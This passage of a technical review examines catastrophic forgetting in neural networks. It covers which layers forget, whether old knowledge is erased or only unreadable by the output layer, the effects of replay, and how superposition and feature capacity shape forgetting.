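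Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by adding a third class, "other", to the first task, filled with pictures from the remaining CIFAR-10 classes. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. They also blended the images and labels of the old task with those of a dissimilar new one in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. A blend with none of the new task is just the old task, so low forgetting at that end is expected. In the CIFAR-100 setting, they changed the pictures for only two of six categories, medium and small mammals. Among the four unchanged categories, accuracy fell more for large carnivores than for vehicles, food containers or electrical devices.

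*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) cites two other studies that also found that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. Masip and colleagues attribute this pattern to features that both tasks activate but use differently. However, *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows for linear models that forgetting need not fall as tasks become more similar. In one sequence of four tasks, where tasks 1 and 2 share features that tasks 3 and 4 don't use, making tasks 1 and 2 less alike reduces forgetting.

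Which tasks cause the most forgetting also depends on the size of the model. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives an exact formula for forgetting across two linear regression tasks. In a critically parameterized model, which has barely enough parameters to fit its data, the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting, rather than forgetting peaking at intermediate similarity. This is likely because unrelated tasks can avoid overlapping only if the model has spare dimensions.

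There is little evidence outside supervised learning. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that learn from rewards, found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own. Its tasks covered a limited range of similarity, and the effect seemed to depend on how complex the tasks were. In some of its results, forgetting even spiked less often at intermediate similarity.

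### Networks in which the lower layers forget

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) directly challenged the claim that higher layers forget most. They fitted a linear probe to every layer of several image classifiers. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers mostly compressed the representation, drawing images of the same class together until the activations occupied only about as many dimensions as there were classes. They call the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel.

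They then trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes, followed by the other five. They saved the extractor and the tunnel after each task so that they could combine an extractor saved after one task with a tunnel saved after the other. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They split it into two tasks of 50 classes each and used images of 32×32 and 224×224 pixels. The table gives accuracy on the first task.

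| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 32×32 | ResNet-18, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.0% | 64.0% | 74.4% |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5% | 37.6% | 54.3% |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.7% | 29.8% | 21.6% |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% |

In VGG-19, swapping the tunnel made practically no difference, and all the forgetting was in the extractor. Masarczyk and colleagues explain that a tunnel that squeezes images into five clusters works for any five classes. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, a tunnel trained on the task with fewer did poorly on the task with more. The tunnel also made the old knowledge harder to recover. After task 2, a new linear classifier scored 74% on the first task when placed on the extractor's output, but 56% when placed after the tunnel.

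They attribute the disagreement with Ramasesh and colleagues to network size, because the earlier study used a VGG-13 with layers a quarter of the usual width. A narrow network has less spare capacity, so it needs more of its layers to build features and has a shorter tunnel. When they repeated the layer swaps at a quarter, one and two times the normal width, the pattern changed. Ramasesh and colleagues had also varied width and seen little effect on forgetting, but they measured the total amount, and width could change which layers forget without changing that total.

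Harun and colleagues' results contradict the idea that the tunnel is interchangeable. When they combined the original extractor with the tunnel from after task 2, the network lost 26 points at low resolution and 20 at high resolution. They conclude that the later layers play an essential role in forgetting, in line with Ramasesh and colleagues. But in their experiments, those layers don't account for most of the loss. At high resolution, the network lost 54 points on the first task. Restoring only the old extractor recovers 34 of them, and restoring only the old tunnel recovers 1. The other 19 return only when both are restored. At low resolution, the corresponding figures are 17, 9 and 17 of 44. The extractor accounts for more of the loss than the tunnel, as expected given that it contains most of the layers.

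Harun and colleagues also show that not every network has a tunnel. Of 64 image classifiers, 39 had a strong tunnel and 4 had essentially none. Training on more classes, on higher-resolution images or on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images weakened the tunnel, while the number of parameters per training image mattered less than Masarczyk and colleagues had thought. Among eight widely used models pretrained on ImageNet, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and these were weak. The extreme result from VGG-19 is therefore a poor guide to large image models trained on varied data.

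### Larger models

Two recent results also point away from the top layers. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, Masip and colleagues found that allocated capacity (a measure of how exclusively each feature occupies its direction) rose in earlier layers and fell in the last layer, a finding they call tentative. In language models, Zheng, Cai and colleagues raised accuracy on an old task from 11% to 44% by freezing the bottom layers during later training (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025).

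Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed layer-by-layer measurements in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a model with about 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images, on five narrow skills in turn, and tracked its general ability on eight other benchmarks. Each layer of the model adds a vector to a running total, and a final matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next word or word piece. The researchers recorded what each layer added before and after fine-tuning and applied the final matrix directly to the difference. The last four or five of the 28 layers accounted for the vast majority of the shift in scores. Most of the shift came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately, rather than from attention, which combines information across positions.

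This method shows where a change reaches the output, not where it starts. If fine-tuning alters layer 3 and layer 25's output changes as a result, the method attributes that part of the shift to layer 25, even if layer 25's weights did not change. It also converts the early layers' contributions directly into word scores, although much of what those layers add may affect the output only after later layers have processed it.

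Zhu and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. Updating only the first 23 layers taught the new skills about as well as updating all 28, with much less forgetting. Updating only the last five caused little forgetting but also taught the model little. So the last layers contribute to the damage, but mainly when the layers below them are learning too. The result also fits with Zheng and colleagues' success in freezing the bottom layers, because training only the last five layers also freezes the layers below them. A freezing method that prevents forgetting may do so by preventing learning, so comparisons need to include accuracy on the new task.

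Zhu and colleagues also compared how much harm each skill did when they trained the whole language part of the model on that skill alone:

| New skill | Gain on the skill | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying bird species | +40.0 points | 0.0 |
| Answering medical questions | +26.8 | −0.7 |
| Reading text in images | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Reading clocks | +72.6 | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | +16.3 | −7.7 |

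The amount a model learns from a new task hardly predicts the damage to earlier ones. Counting did the most harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its answers always having the form "There are [number] [objects] in this image." After training on counting, the model produced counts even when the prompt asked for a description of a photograph, and the probability it gave to number words rose along with the forgetting. Similarity between the old and new images would not have predicted this. Because a language model uses one output layer for every task, a bias in that layer can affect all of them.

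Palit and colleagues found another case in which fine-tuning disrupted unrelated knowledge. They pretrained a transformer on two separate sets of facts, then fine-tuned it on new facts that overlapped with only one set. Recall of the overlapping set stayed mostly intact, while recall of the unrelated set collapsed before later recovering. They attribute this to fine-tuning moving all the old representations together. In the frozen-feature model, unrelated facts are safe only if their representations overlap little with those of the new facts, and a shift common to all the old representations breaks that condition.

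### What would reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Low CKA shows only that a layer changed. Freezing a layer tests whether the new task needs that layer to change, while swapping in old weights tests whether the change harmed the old task. Allocated capacity describes how cleanly a layer stores its features, whether or not later layers use them. The gain in capacity that Masip and colleagues found in early layers is thus compatible with the last layer causing most of the lost accuracy. Even swapping in old weights can't always show how much of the loss each part of a network caused, since some of the accuracy lost in ResNet-18 returns only when both parts are restored.

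The settings also differ. Ramasesh and colleagues and Masarczyk and colleagues trained small image classifiers from scratch on a few classes, with a separate output head for each task. Forgetting in these networks seems to be concentrated in the layers that build the features distinguishing one task's classes from another's. Those layers can be near the output in a narrow network and much earlier in a wide one. Large pretrained models already have general features and use a single output layer for every task, so a small change near the output can harm many tasks even if the earlier layers change little.

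A fair comparison would use the same tasks on networks of several widths and types, with and without pretraining. It would freeze each block of layers in turn, swap each block's weights in both directions, and report accuracy on the old and new tasks each time. Masarczyk and colleagues came closest by swapping weights at three network widths, but they did this only for VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

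## Is old knowledge erased, or can the output layer no longer read it?

Ramasesh and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to a VGG network's activations and recovered nearly all the accuracy the network had lost on its first task. If that result is typical, forgetting happens mostly because the output layer no longer matches a representation that is still good, and a little old data could fix the mismatch. Researchers disagree about how typical it is, mainly because they compare the recovered accuracy with different baselines.

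### Refitting the readout

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues measured both output forgetting and representation forgetting. They focused mainly on plain fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn without trying to prevent forgetting. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, with a separate output head for each task. A ResNet-18 reached about 82% accuracy on the first task right after learning it. The table shows its accuracy on that task after training on all ten.

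| Training method | Network's own readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

The larger replay buffer beats plain fine-tuning by 40.5 points with the network's own output layer, but by only 11.2 points when that layer is refitted. In this comparison, replay seems to mainly protect the match between the output layer and the representation.

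Similarly, making the fine-tuned network four times as wide left the accuracy of its own readout almost unchanged, at 21.2%, but raised that of the refitted readout from 64.8% to 70.5%. Earlier work that looked only at outputs had concluded that larger models forget less only if they are pretrained.

The gap between plain fine-tuning and specialized methods also narrowed over long sequences. Davari, Asadi and colleagues split a low-resolution version of ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes. By the later tasks, plain fine-tuning's accuracy on the first task, measured after refitting the output layer, had caught up with LwF's. Fine-tuning with a supervised contrastive loss, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently, overtook replay with five images per class, although it never saw old images again.

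They used this to repair the network's predictions after training. The network processes five stored images from each old class, averages the representations within each class, and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, this reached an average accuracy of 53.9%. Replay reached 54.8% with the same number of stored images, but it used them throughout training and needed about twice the computation.

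Davari, Asadi and colleagues also repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues with a probe on each block of layers. The ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block fell by only 5.7 points. A probe on the block below lost 1.1 points, although Ramasesh and colleagues had measured a CKA of just 0.31 there. Probes on the two lowest blocks improved slightly. Much of the change that CKA measured near the output therefore had little effect on how well a probe could perform the first task.

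Davari, Asadi and colleagues concluded that representations under plain fine-tuning often "undergo minimal forgetting". They tested only task-incremental learning, and most of their comparisons tracked the first task, which turned out to be a special case.

### How much was there to lose?

A probe can score well on a task that the network has never learned. Photographs of different things share edges, textures and shapes, so a network trained on some of them already has a useful representation of the rest. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) base their reply on this in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They split MiniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes, then trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks and held out the last. In an early version of the paper, they also trained a network only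 on the final task of the sequence. A probe on that network scored 74.8% on task 6, whose classes the network had never seen, compared with 20% for chance.

The usual score for representation forgetting ignores this head start, because it counts only the points lost since the network finished the task. Hess and colleagues divide that loss by the points gained from training on the task:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}},$$

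where $r$ is the accuracy of either the network's own readout or a refitted one, just before the task, right after it, and at some later point. For example, take a task with five classes and the following invented figures:

| Readout | Before the task | Right after | At the end | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own | 20% | 85% | 22% | 63 | 97% |
| Refitted | 70% | 85% | 72% | 13 | 87% |

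The representation has lost about a fifth as many accuracy points as the output, but both have lost nearly all the accuracy that training on the task added. These two measures of forgetting rarely disagree for the output, which starts at chance because its head has not yet been trained, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the representation.

The real results resembled the example. On task 6, the representation and the output each lost nearly all of their gains, and for later tasks the representation lost at least as large a share as the output. The first few tasks were an exception. For task 1 in particular, the representation's relative forgetting leveled off after one or two more tasks, well short of a complete loss, while the output's kept rising.

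To test whether the network had retained anything from those early tasks, Hess and colleagues trained another network on the same sequence without one of the tasks, repeating this for each of the first nine. They then compared the two networks using probes on the omitted task. Right after the original network trained on that task, it led by 12 to 23 points. By the end of the sequence, its lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, which in most cases was no larger than the uncertainty. For task 1, the lead fell from 23.4 points to 0.1.

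The knowledge that seemed to survive from the first task was therefore general knowledge that the other tasks also taught. A network first learns it during task 1, so it counts toward the gain from that task, and later tasks keep refreshing it. In the invented example, if the network trained without the task ended at 71%, training on the task would explain only one point of the final 72%.

A new readout could use the ability behind the 64.8% that plain fine-tuning kept on CIFAR-100. But without a network that skipped the first task for comparison, we can't tell how much of that ability came from learning the task. The two groups' measurements don't conflict. Davari, Asadi and colleagues showed that the old task remains solvable from the representation, while Hess and colleagues showed that having trained on it made almost no difference by the end.

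Relative forgetting doesn't show how much a network learned from a task. The score is 100% whether later training removes a gain of two points or a gain of 60. It can also exceed 100%, and it becomes erratic when the gain is small. Hess and colleagues saw this with Barlow Twins, a method that learns from images without labels and gained little from any single task. Comparing the network with one that skipped the task avoids dividing by the gain, but requires another training run for every task studied.

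Hess and colleagues also tested whether the lost features were useful for anything except the old task. They saved a copy of the network after each task, joined the representations from all the copies, and fitted a probe to the result. This ensemble learns the same way as the fine-tuned network but forgets nothing. On a task that neither had seen, both scored about 64% after the first training task. After all 19, the fine-tuned network scored 70.4% and the ensemble 82.0%. The ensemble gives a probe many more activations to use, but it kept a clear advantage when the researchers compressed its representation to the original size. The forgotten features were therefore useful well beyond the tasks that had produced them.

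Two networks with equal probe accuracy might still relearn the task at different speeds, which these experiments did not test. All the tasks used ordinary photographs from one collection, so training on one task could easily help with another. Hess and colleagues expect even more forgetting when tasks are less related.

### Why forgetting levels off

Kim and colleagues tried to derive the shape of the forgetting curve using their representation discrepancy $D$ (the worst error left by the best linear map from the later activations back to the earlier ones). In the network they study, each layer applies ReLU (which sets negative activations to zero) to the activations of the layer below, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. $W$ is a layer's weight matrix right after the old task, and $W'$ is its weight matrix after further tasks.

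They assume that some matrix $T$ turns the later weights back into the earlier ones, so that $TW' = W$. To test this, they fitted $T$ for a plain network trained on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks and a ResNet trained on 50 ImageNet tasks, and the difference between $TW'$ and $W$ approached zero. For square matrices this is a weak requirement, because any invertible $W'$ meets it, however much training has changed the weights.

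A layer's response to an old input can change because the layer's own weights have changed or because the activations it receives have moved. Let $d$ be the farthest that any old input's activations have moved in the layer below, and $R_{k-1}$ the length of the longest old activation vector there. For any $T$, the error at layer $k$ is at most

$$d\,\|TW'\| + R_{k-1}\,\|TW' - W\|.$$

Choosing $T$ so that $TW' = W$ removes the second term but leaves the full effect of the movement in the first. Shrinking $TW'$ reduces the first term and increases the second. Kim and colleagues compromise with $TW' = W/(1+\omega^2)$, where $\omega = d/R_{k-1}$ is the relative movement. After replacing the size of $W$ with quantities that are easier to interpret, they get

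$$D \le \mu\,c\,R_k\,\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}.$$

$R_k$ is the length of the longest old activation vector at layer $k$. The constants $\mu$ and $c$ are at least 1 and are larger when the weights and the ReLU step shrink the signal more.

Kim and colleagues then assume that the movement $d$ grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. Earlier theory supports growth no faster than this, but nobody has proved that $d$ grows at least this fast. Under this assumption, the bound rises until $\omega$ reaches $1+\sqrt2$, where the fraction is about 1.21, and then settles back toward $\mu c R_k$. They call these the forgetting phase and the saturation phase. In their networks, $R_k$ grew almost linearly with layer number, so the bound predicts more forgetting in higher layers. They also assume that one task changes a wide layer's weights proportionally less than a narrow layer's, which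 implies that wide networks take longer to reach the plateau.

We can learn little about what a network retains from the plateau in the bound. Setting $T$ to zero gives an error of at most $R_k$, so $D$ cannot exceed $R_k$ even for two unrelated networks, and the bound levels off at $R_k$ or higher. The theorem therefore does not settle whether forgetting stops short of complete erasure, and only the experiments provide evidence on that.

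Kim and colleagues trained a nine-block ResNet on 50 tasks, with two CIFAR-100 classes or five ImageNet classes per task, and tracked a probe on the first task. Representation forgetting rose for about ten tasks and then stayed within a band. As the theory predicts, higher blocks reached this plateau sooner and wider networks later. However, the researchers located the turning points by fitting a smooth curve to noisy data. $D$ explained 88% of the variation in representation forgetting on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet.

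The width result may not always hold. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra width helps only under some conditions, and traces contradictory findings about model size to how much a network's features change during training. Features barely change in the "lazy" regime and change a lot in the "rich" regime.

At every layer, the final network was much closer to the network saved after task 1 than an untrained network was. Kim and colleagues conclude that it had kept a good deal of information about task 1. But judging by the left-out-task experiment, a network trained only on the other 49 tasks would probably also be closer than an untrained one, because it would have learned the same general features. The comparison shows that the final network has not returned to a random state, but it can't separate memory of task 1 from general skill with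 photographs.

### Why a small replay buffer saves the features but not the readout

Replaying even a few old examples protects the representation much more than the output layer. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained ResNets and vision transformers on ten-task sequences from three image collections, storing between none and all of each old task's images. A small buffer of stored images prevented most of the forgetting in the representation, which they call "deep" forgetting. Forgetting at the output, which they call "shallow", fell much more slowly, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data.

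The gap between output forgetting and representation forgetting was widest when all tasks shared one head. In a harder test, the researchers limited the representation to ten activations, split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, and stored 5% of the old images. In class-incremental learning, output forgetting was 52 points and representation forgetting was 26. When each task had its own head, the figures were 18 and 15. So when the layer is narrow, a substantial part of the forgetting can still be in the representation.

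To explain the gap, Lanzillotta and colleagues use neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The representations of training images from the same class converge toward their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the readout's weights line up with those averages. The readout then uses only the directions that separate the averages, which the researchers call the active subspace. There is one fewer of these directions than there are classes.

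Without replay, the averages of old classes had almost no component in the active subspace shortly after a task switch, just like the averages of classes the network had not yet encountered. This agrees with the left-out-task result. By the end of training on a new task, the network represents an old class much like one it never learned along the directions that the readout uses.

Differences between the old classes can survive in the remaining directions. According to the theory, once the readout has lined up with the new averages, training no longer changes the old signal there, except through weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The signal shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With the values used for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 (0.1 and 0.0001), it would take about 69,000 steps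 to halve, or a little over four tasks' worth of training. Weight decay also indirectly protects the signal by keeping the new classes' averages from growing large enough to drown out the old differences.

With replay, Lanzillotta and colleagues model each old class as a mixture. A share $\pi$ of its representation behaves like a class in the current training data and the rest like an unseen class, and $\pi$ rises with the size of the buffer. They measure separability as the squared distance between two class averages divided by the classes' total variance. In the model this ratio does not fall to zero but settles at a level proportional to

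$$\frac{\pi^2}{(1-\pi)^2}.$$

Any buffer therefore preserves some separability, but the guarantee can be very weak. If $\pi$ is 0.1, the expression is about 0.012, which would allow two classes to overlap almost completely. The measured probe accuracy is stronger evidence that small buffers work. The researchers also acknowledge that the mixture is a simplification and that the theory covers only the end of long training, not the first steps of a new task, when much of the forgetting probably begins.

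The same collapse explains why the readout does poorly. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is $+1$ for one old class and $-1$ for the other, and the second varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes. If the few stored images have collapsed onto their class averages, their second activation is always zero. A readout that uses only the first activation then classifies every stored image correctly, and so does one that adds the two activations together. On the old images outside the buffer, the readout that uses only the first activation is still always right, but the one that adds them is right only about 69% of the time. Training on the buffer doesn't favor the better readout because both fit the stored images.

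The stored images also misrepresent the old classes' averages, placing them farther from the center than they really are. To measure how much each error lowers accuracy, Lanzillotta and colleagues built classifiers directly from the class averages and the spread of the representations, using a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy fell when they used the buffer's averages instead of the true ones, and also when they ignored the true spread. A classifier that took both from the buffer did worse than the network's own readout.

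A continual learner that refits its readout on a handful of stored images may therefore recover much less than a probe suggests. Researchers fit the probe on all the old task's training images, whereas the learner faces the same ambiguity as during replay. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical setting that replaying old examples can make forgetting worse.

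### Choosing the baseline

Whether the old knowledge counts as erased depends on which network the later one has to beat. Each choice answers a different question.

| Compare the later network with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same network right after the old task | How many points a refitted readout has lost |
| The same network just before the old task | How much of the gain from the old task is gone |
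| A network that skipped the old task | Whether anything specific to the old task remains |
| An untrained network | Whether any useful features remain at all |

For someone who has labeled data from the old task and wants to use the network on it again, the right comparison is with the same network just after it learned the task. Davari, Asadi and colleagues are right that, for this purpose, the network's own output layer greatly overstates the damage, and refitting that layer is often an easy repair. For someone who wants to know what the network retains from its earlier training, a network that skipped the task is the better comparison. Hess and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning left almost nothing specific to the old task, at least in networks trained from scratch on closely related photographs.

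Results from pretrained networks are harder to interpret. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that their pretrained networks had hardly any representation forgetting, even with very little replay. Pretraining on ImageNet may have already made the representation good enough for the old task, leaving little to forget. They measured the points lost since the network finished each task, which can't distinguish this possibility from real retention of what the network learned on the task. Comparing pretrained networks that did and didn't train on the old task, with and without replay, would show whether replay preserves what the old task taught or only the general features from pretraining.

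## What can happen to a single feature during later training?

A probe scores a whole representation, so if a refitted readout loses 13 points, the score doesn't show whether one feature vanished or many became slightly harder to read. Masip and colleagues therefore track features one at a time. In their account, later training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length. How much harm this does depends on the other features in the layer.

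### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with $m$ activations has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. When it encodes more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was present in only 5% of inputs, the network stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

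Overlapping features interfere less when they are rare, because they seldom occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share one activation. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. A ReLU decoder that separates these cases fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If $p$ is 0.05, that happens in one input out of 400, and the decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are.

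A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws the same distinction between representing a feature linearly and being able to read it linearly. But in some cases no decoder can recover the lost information. If three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and all three are equally present, their vectors add up to zero, the same as when none of them is present.

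### Allocated capacity

To measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's vector and the sum runs over all the layer's features, including $i$ itself. Elhage and colleagues introduced the quantity as "feature dimensionality", and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave it the name capacity. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and falls toward 0 as other features crowd its direction. A feature with a vector of length zero gets a capacity of 0. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

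For two features with vectors of length 1 at right angles, $\phi_1\cdot\phi_2$ is 0 and both capacities are 1. If later training rotates the vectors toward each other until their cosine is 0.8, each capacity becomes

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.8^2} = \frac{1}{1.64} \approx 0.61.$$

If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its dot product with itself is 0.25 and its dot product with the second vector is 0.4. The capacities are now

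$$C_1 = \frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.28, \qquad C_2 = \frac{1^2}{1^2+0.4^2} \approx 0.86.$$

Masip and colleagues call the first step overlap and the second fading. When one of two overlapping features fades, it loses capacity and its neighbor gains some of what it lost. A feature can therefore also lose capacity because a neighbor grows. If the vectors had stayed at right angles, halving one would have left both capacities at 1.

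A feature that keeps all its capacity can still become unreadable to the network. If its vector rotates or changes length and the readout doesn't adjust, the readout picks up a weaker, stronger or different signal. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. The rotated layer in the opening section (case A) is a pure example.

### Which damage a new readout can repair

Scherlis and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, $C_i$ is the share of feature $i$'s variance that a readout explains when it points along the feature's own vector. A refitted readout can point in another direction and explain more of the variance. Masip and colleagues argue that new readouts can repair misalignment, but their claim that later layers can't recover lost capacity is therefore too strong.

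If the first vector in the example is $(1, 0)$ and the second is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a readout along $(1, 0)$ picks up 0.8 of the second feature as interference. A readout along $(1, -\tfrac43)$ gives 1 for the first vector and $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$ for the second, so it recovers the first feature perfectly even though that feature's capacity is 0.61. After the first vector has shrunk to $(0.5, 0)$, a readout along $(2, -\tfrac83)$ is still perfect, but it is twice as long, so it doubles any noise in the activations. Fading therefore does lasting damage when there is noise, as in case C of the opening section.

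Without noise, new linear readouts can fully recover features that overlap or have faded, as long as no feature has disappeared completely and no feature's vector is a weighted sum of the others. When features outnumber dimensions, at least one vector is always such a sum, and linear readouts can't fully recover all the features if they are uncorrelated. The table adds a third feature at $(0, 1)$ to the same two dimensions and compares capacity with the share of variance that the best linear readout explains.

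| Feature | Capacity before fading | Capacity after fading | Best readout before | Best readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (shrinks to half) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Third | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The shares for the best readout add up to 2, the number of dimensions, both before and after the first feature fades. Scherlis and colleagues derive this rule for an alternative definition of capacity that corresponds to the best linear readout. In a crowded layer, fading therefore moves some of what linear readouts can recover from the faded feature to its neighbors, without reducing the total. Refitting the readout can't restore the first feature's share to 0.68 unless the vectors change.

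Only features that occur in the old task's inputs can interfere with recovering a feature on that task. The capacity formula also counts overlap with features that appear only in later tasks, so a feature's capacity can fall without the feature becoming any harder to recover on the old task. A fall in capacity may mean that a feature has become harder to recover, but the direct test is to refit a probe.

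### The feature-reader model

To work out when training would rotate or shrink a feature, Masip and colleagues built a toy network that they call the feature-reader model. Its inputs are the feature activations $f_i(x)$ themselves, so there is no need to discover what the features are. It encodes them as vectors in a smaller layer, and a probe $w$, which here is part of the network and trains along with it, reads the layer to produce an output:

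$$\hat y(x) = w\cdot\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i .$$

Training adjusts the vectors $\phi_i$ and the probe directly to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$. After task A, the network starts task B with a new probe. For one input, the gradient of the error with respect to $\phi_i$ is $(\hat y - y)\,f_i\,w$. Averaged over task B's inputs, a step of size $\eta$ changes the vector by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w .$$

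Here $\gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j$ is how strongly the new probe responds to feature $j$. $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$, which is large when features $i$ and $j are often strongly present together. $\beta_i$, the feature's contribution, is the average of $y f_i$, which is positive if the feature tends to accompany high target outputs and negative if it tends to accompany low ones.

The sum $\sum_j\gamma_j\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $\hat y f_i$, which reflects what the network currently predicts when feature $i$ is present. Subtracting $\beta_i$ leaves the average of $(\hat y - y) f_i$, the network's error on inputs that contain the feature. A feature therefore moves only if it is present in the new task's inputs and the network's errors on those inputs don't average to zero. It always moves along the new probe's direction, regardless of the old probe. The new probe also changes,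 by a sum of the feature vectors weighted by the same bracketed terms.

### The best and worst cases

If tasks A and B use entirely different features, every feature of task A is zero on task B's inputs. Then $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are both zero, so $\phi_i$ doesn't change. Task A's probe isn't being trained either, so its outputs stay exactly the same. This is the best case, but it doesn't hold with weight decay, which shrinks even the vectors that task B doesn't use.

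When the tasks share features, what happens to each feature depends on its role in the new task. For example, the old probe $(1, 0)$ reads a single feature with vector $(1, 0)$ as 1, while the new probe $(0.6, 0.8)$ reads it as 0.6. For simplicity, the new probe stays fixed, and training continues until the new answer is right.

| Role of the feature in task B | Target | Final vector | Length | Old probe's reading |
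|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | none | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Same as in task A | 1 | $(1.24, 0.32)$ | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Present but uninformative | 0 | $(0.64, -0.48)$ | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Opposite to task A | $-1$ | $(0.04, -1.28)$ | 1.28 | 0.04 |

The worst case in Masip and colleagues' analysis is a feature that plays the opposite role in the new task. Training on that task then has to correct the most, and afterwards the old probe can barely detect the feature. Yet the feature's vector has become longer, because the new task also depends on the feature, and in this one-feature example a new readout would recover it completely. A feature that is uninformative for the new task disturbs the old probe less, but it fades. Fading matters more in a crowded layer, where training on the new task does nothing to preserve the feature's share of the space.

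Scherlis and colleagues' work on how training allocates capacity points to the same conclusion. In their toy model, the most important features each get a whole dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. A feature's importance is its weight in the loss, so a feature that mattered only to the old task has no importance once that task's data are gone. As long as such a feature still appears in the new data, the loss favors removing it.

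The effect is stronger when several probes read the layer, as in real networks. The change in $\phi_i$ is then a sum of terms like the one above, one for each probe. An uninformative feature can avoid this pressure if its vector is at right angles to every probe, but each added probe can remove a dimension from the space of such vectors. In a layer of 20 activations, one probe leaves 19 dimensions, five can leave as few as 15, and 20 can leave none.

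All of this assumes that the old probe plays no part in training on task B. If old and new classes share one head, as in class-incremental learning, training on task B also trains the old classes' probes to output zero on the new inputs. Masip and colleagues derive an extra term for this case, which pushes features that appear in the new data away from the old probes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this term is weighted by the probability that the network gives to the old class, so the push is strong only while the network confuses new inputs with old classes.

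### Simulations: shared features, probes and depth

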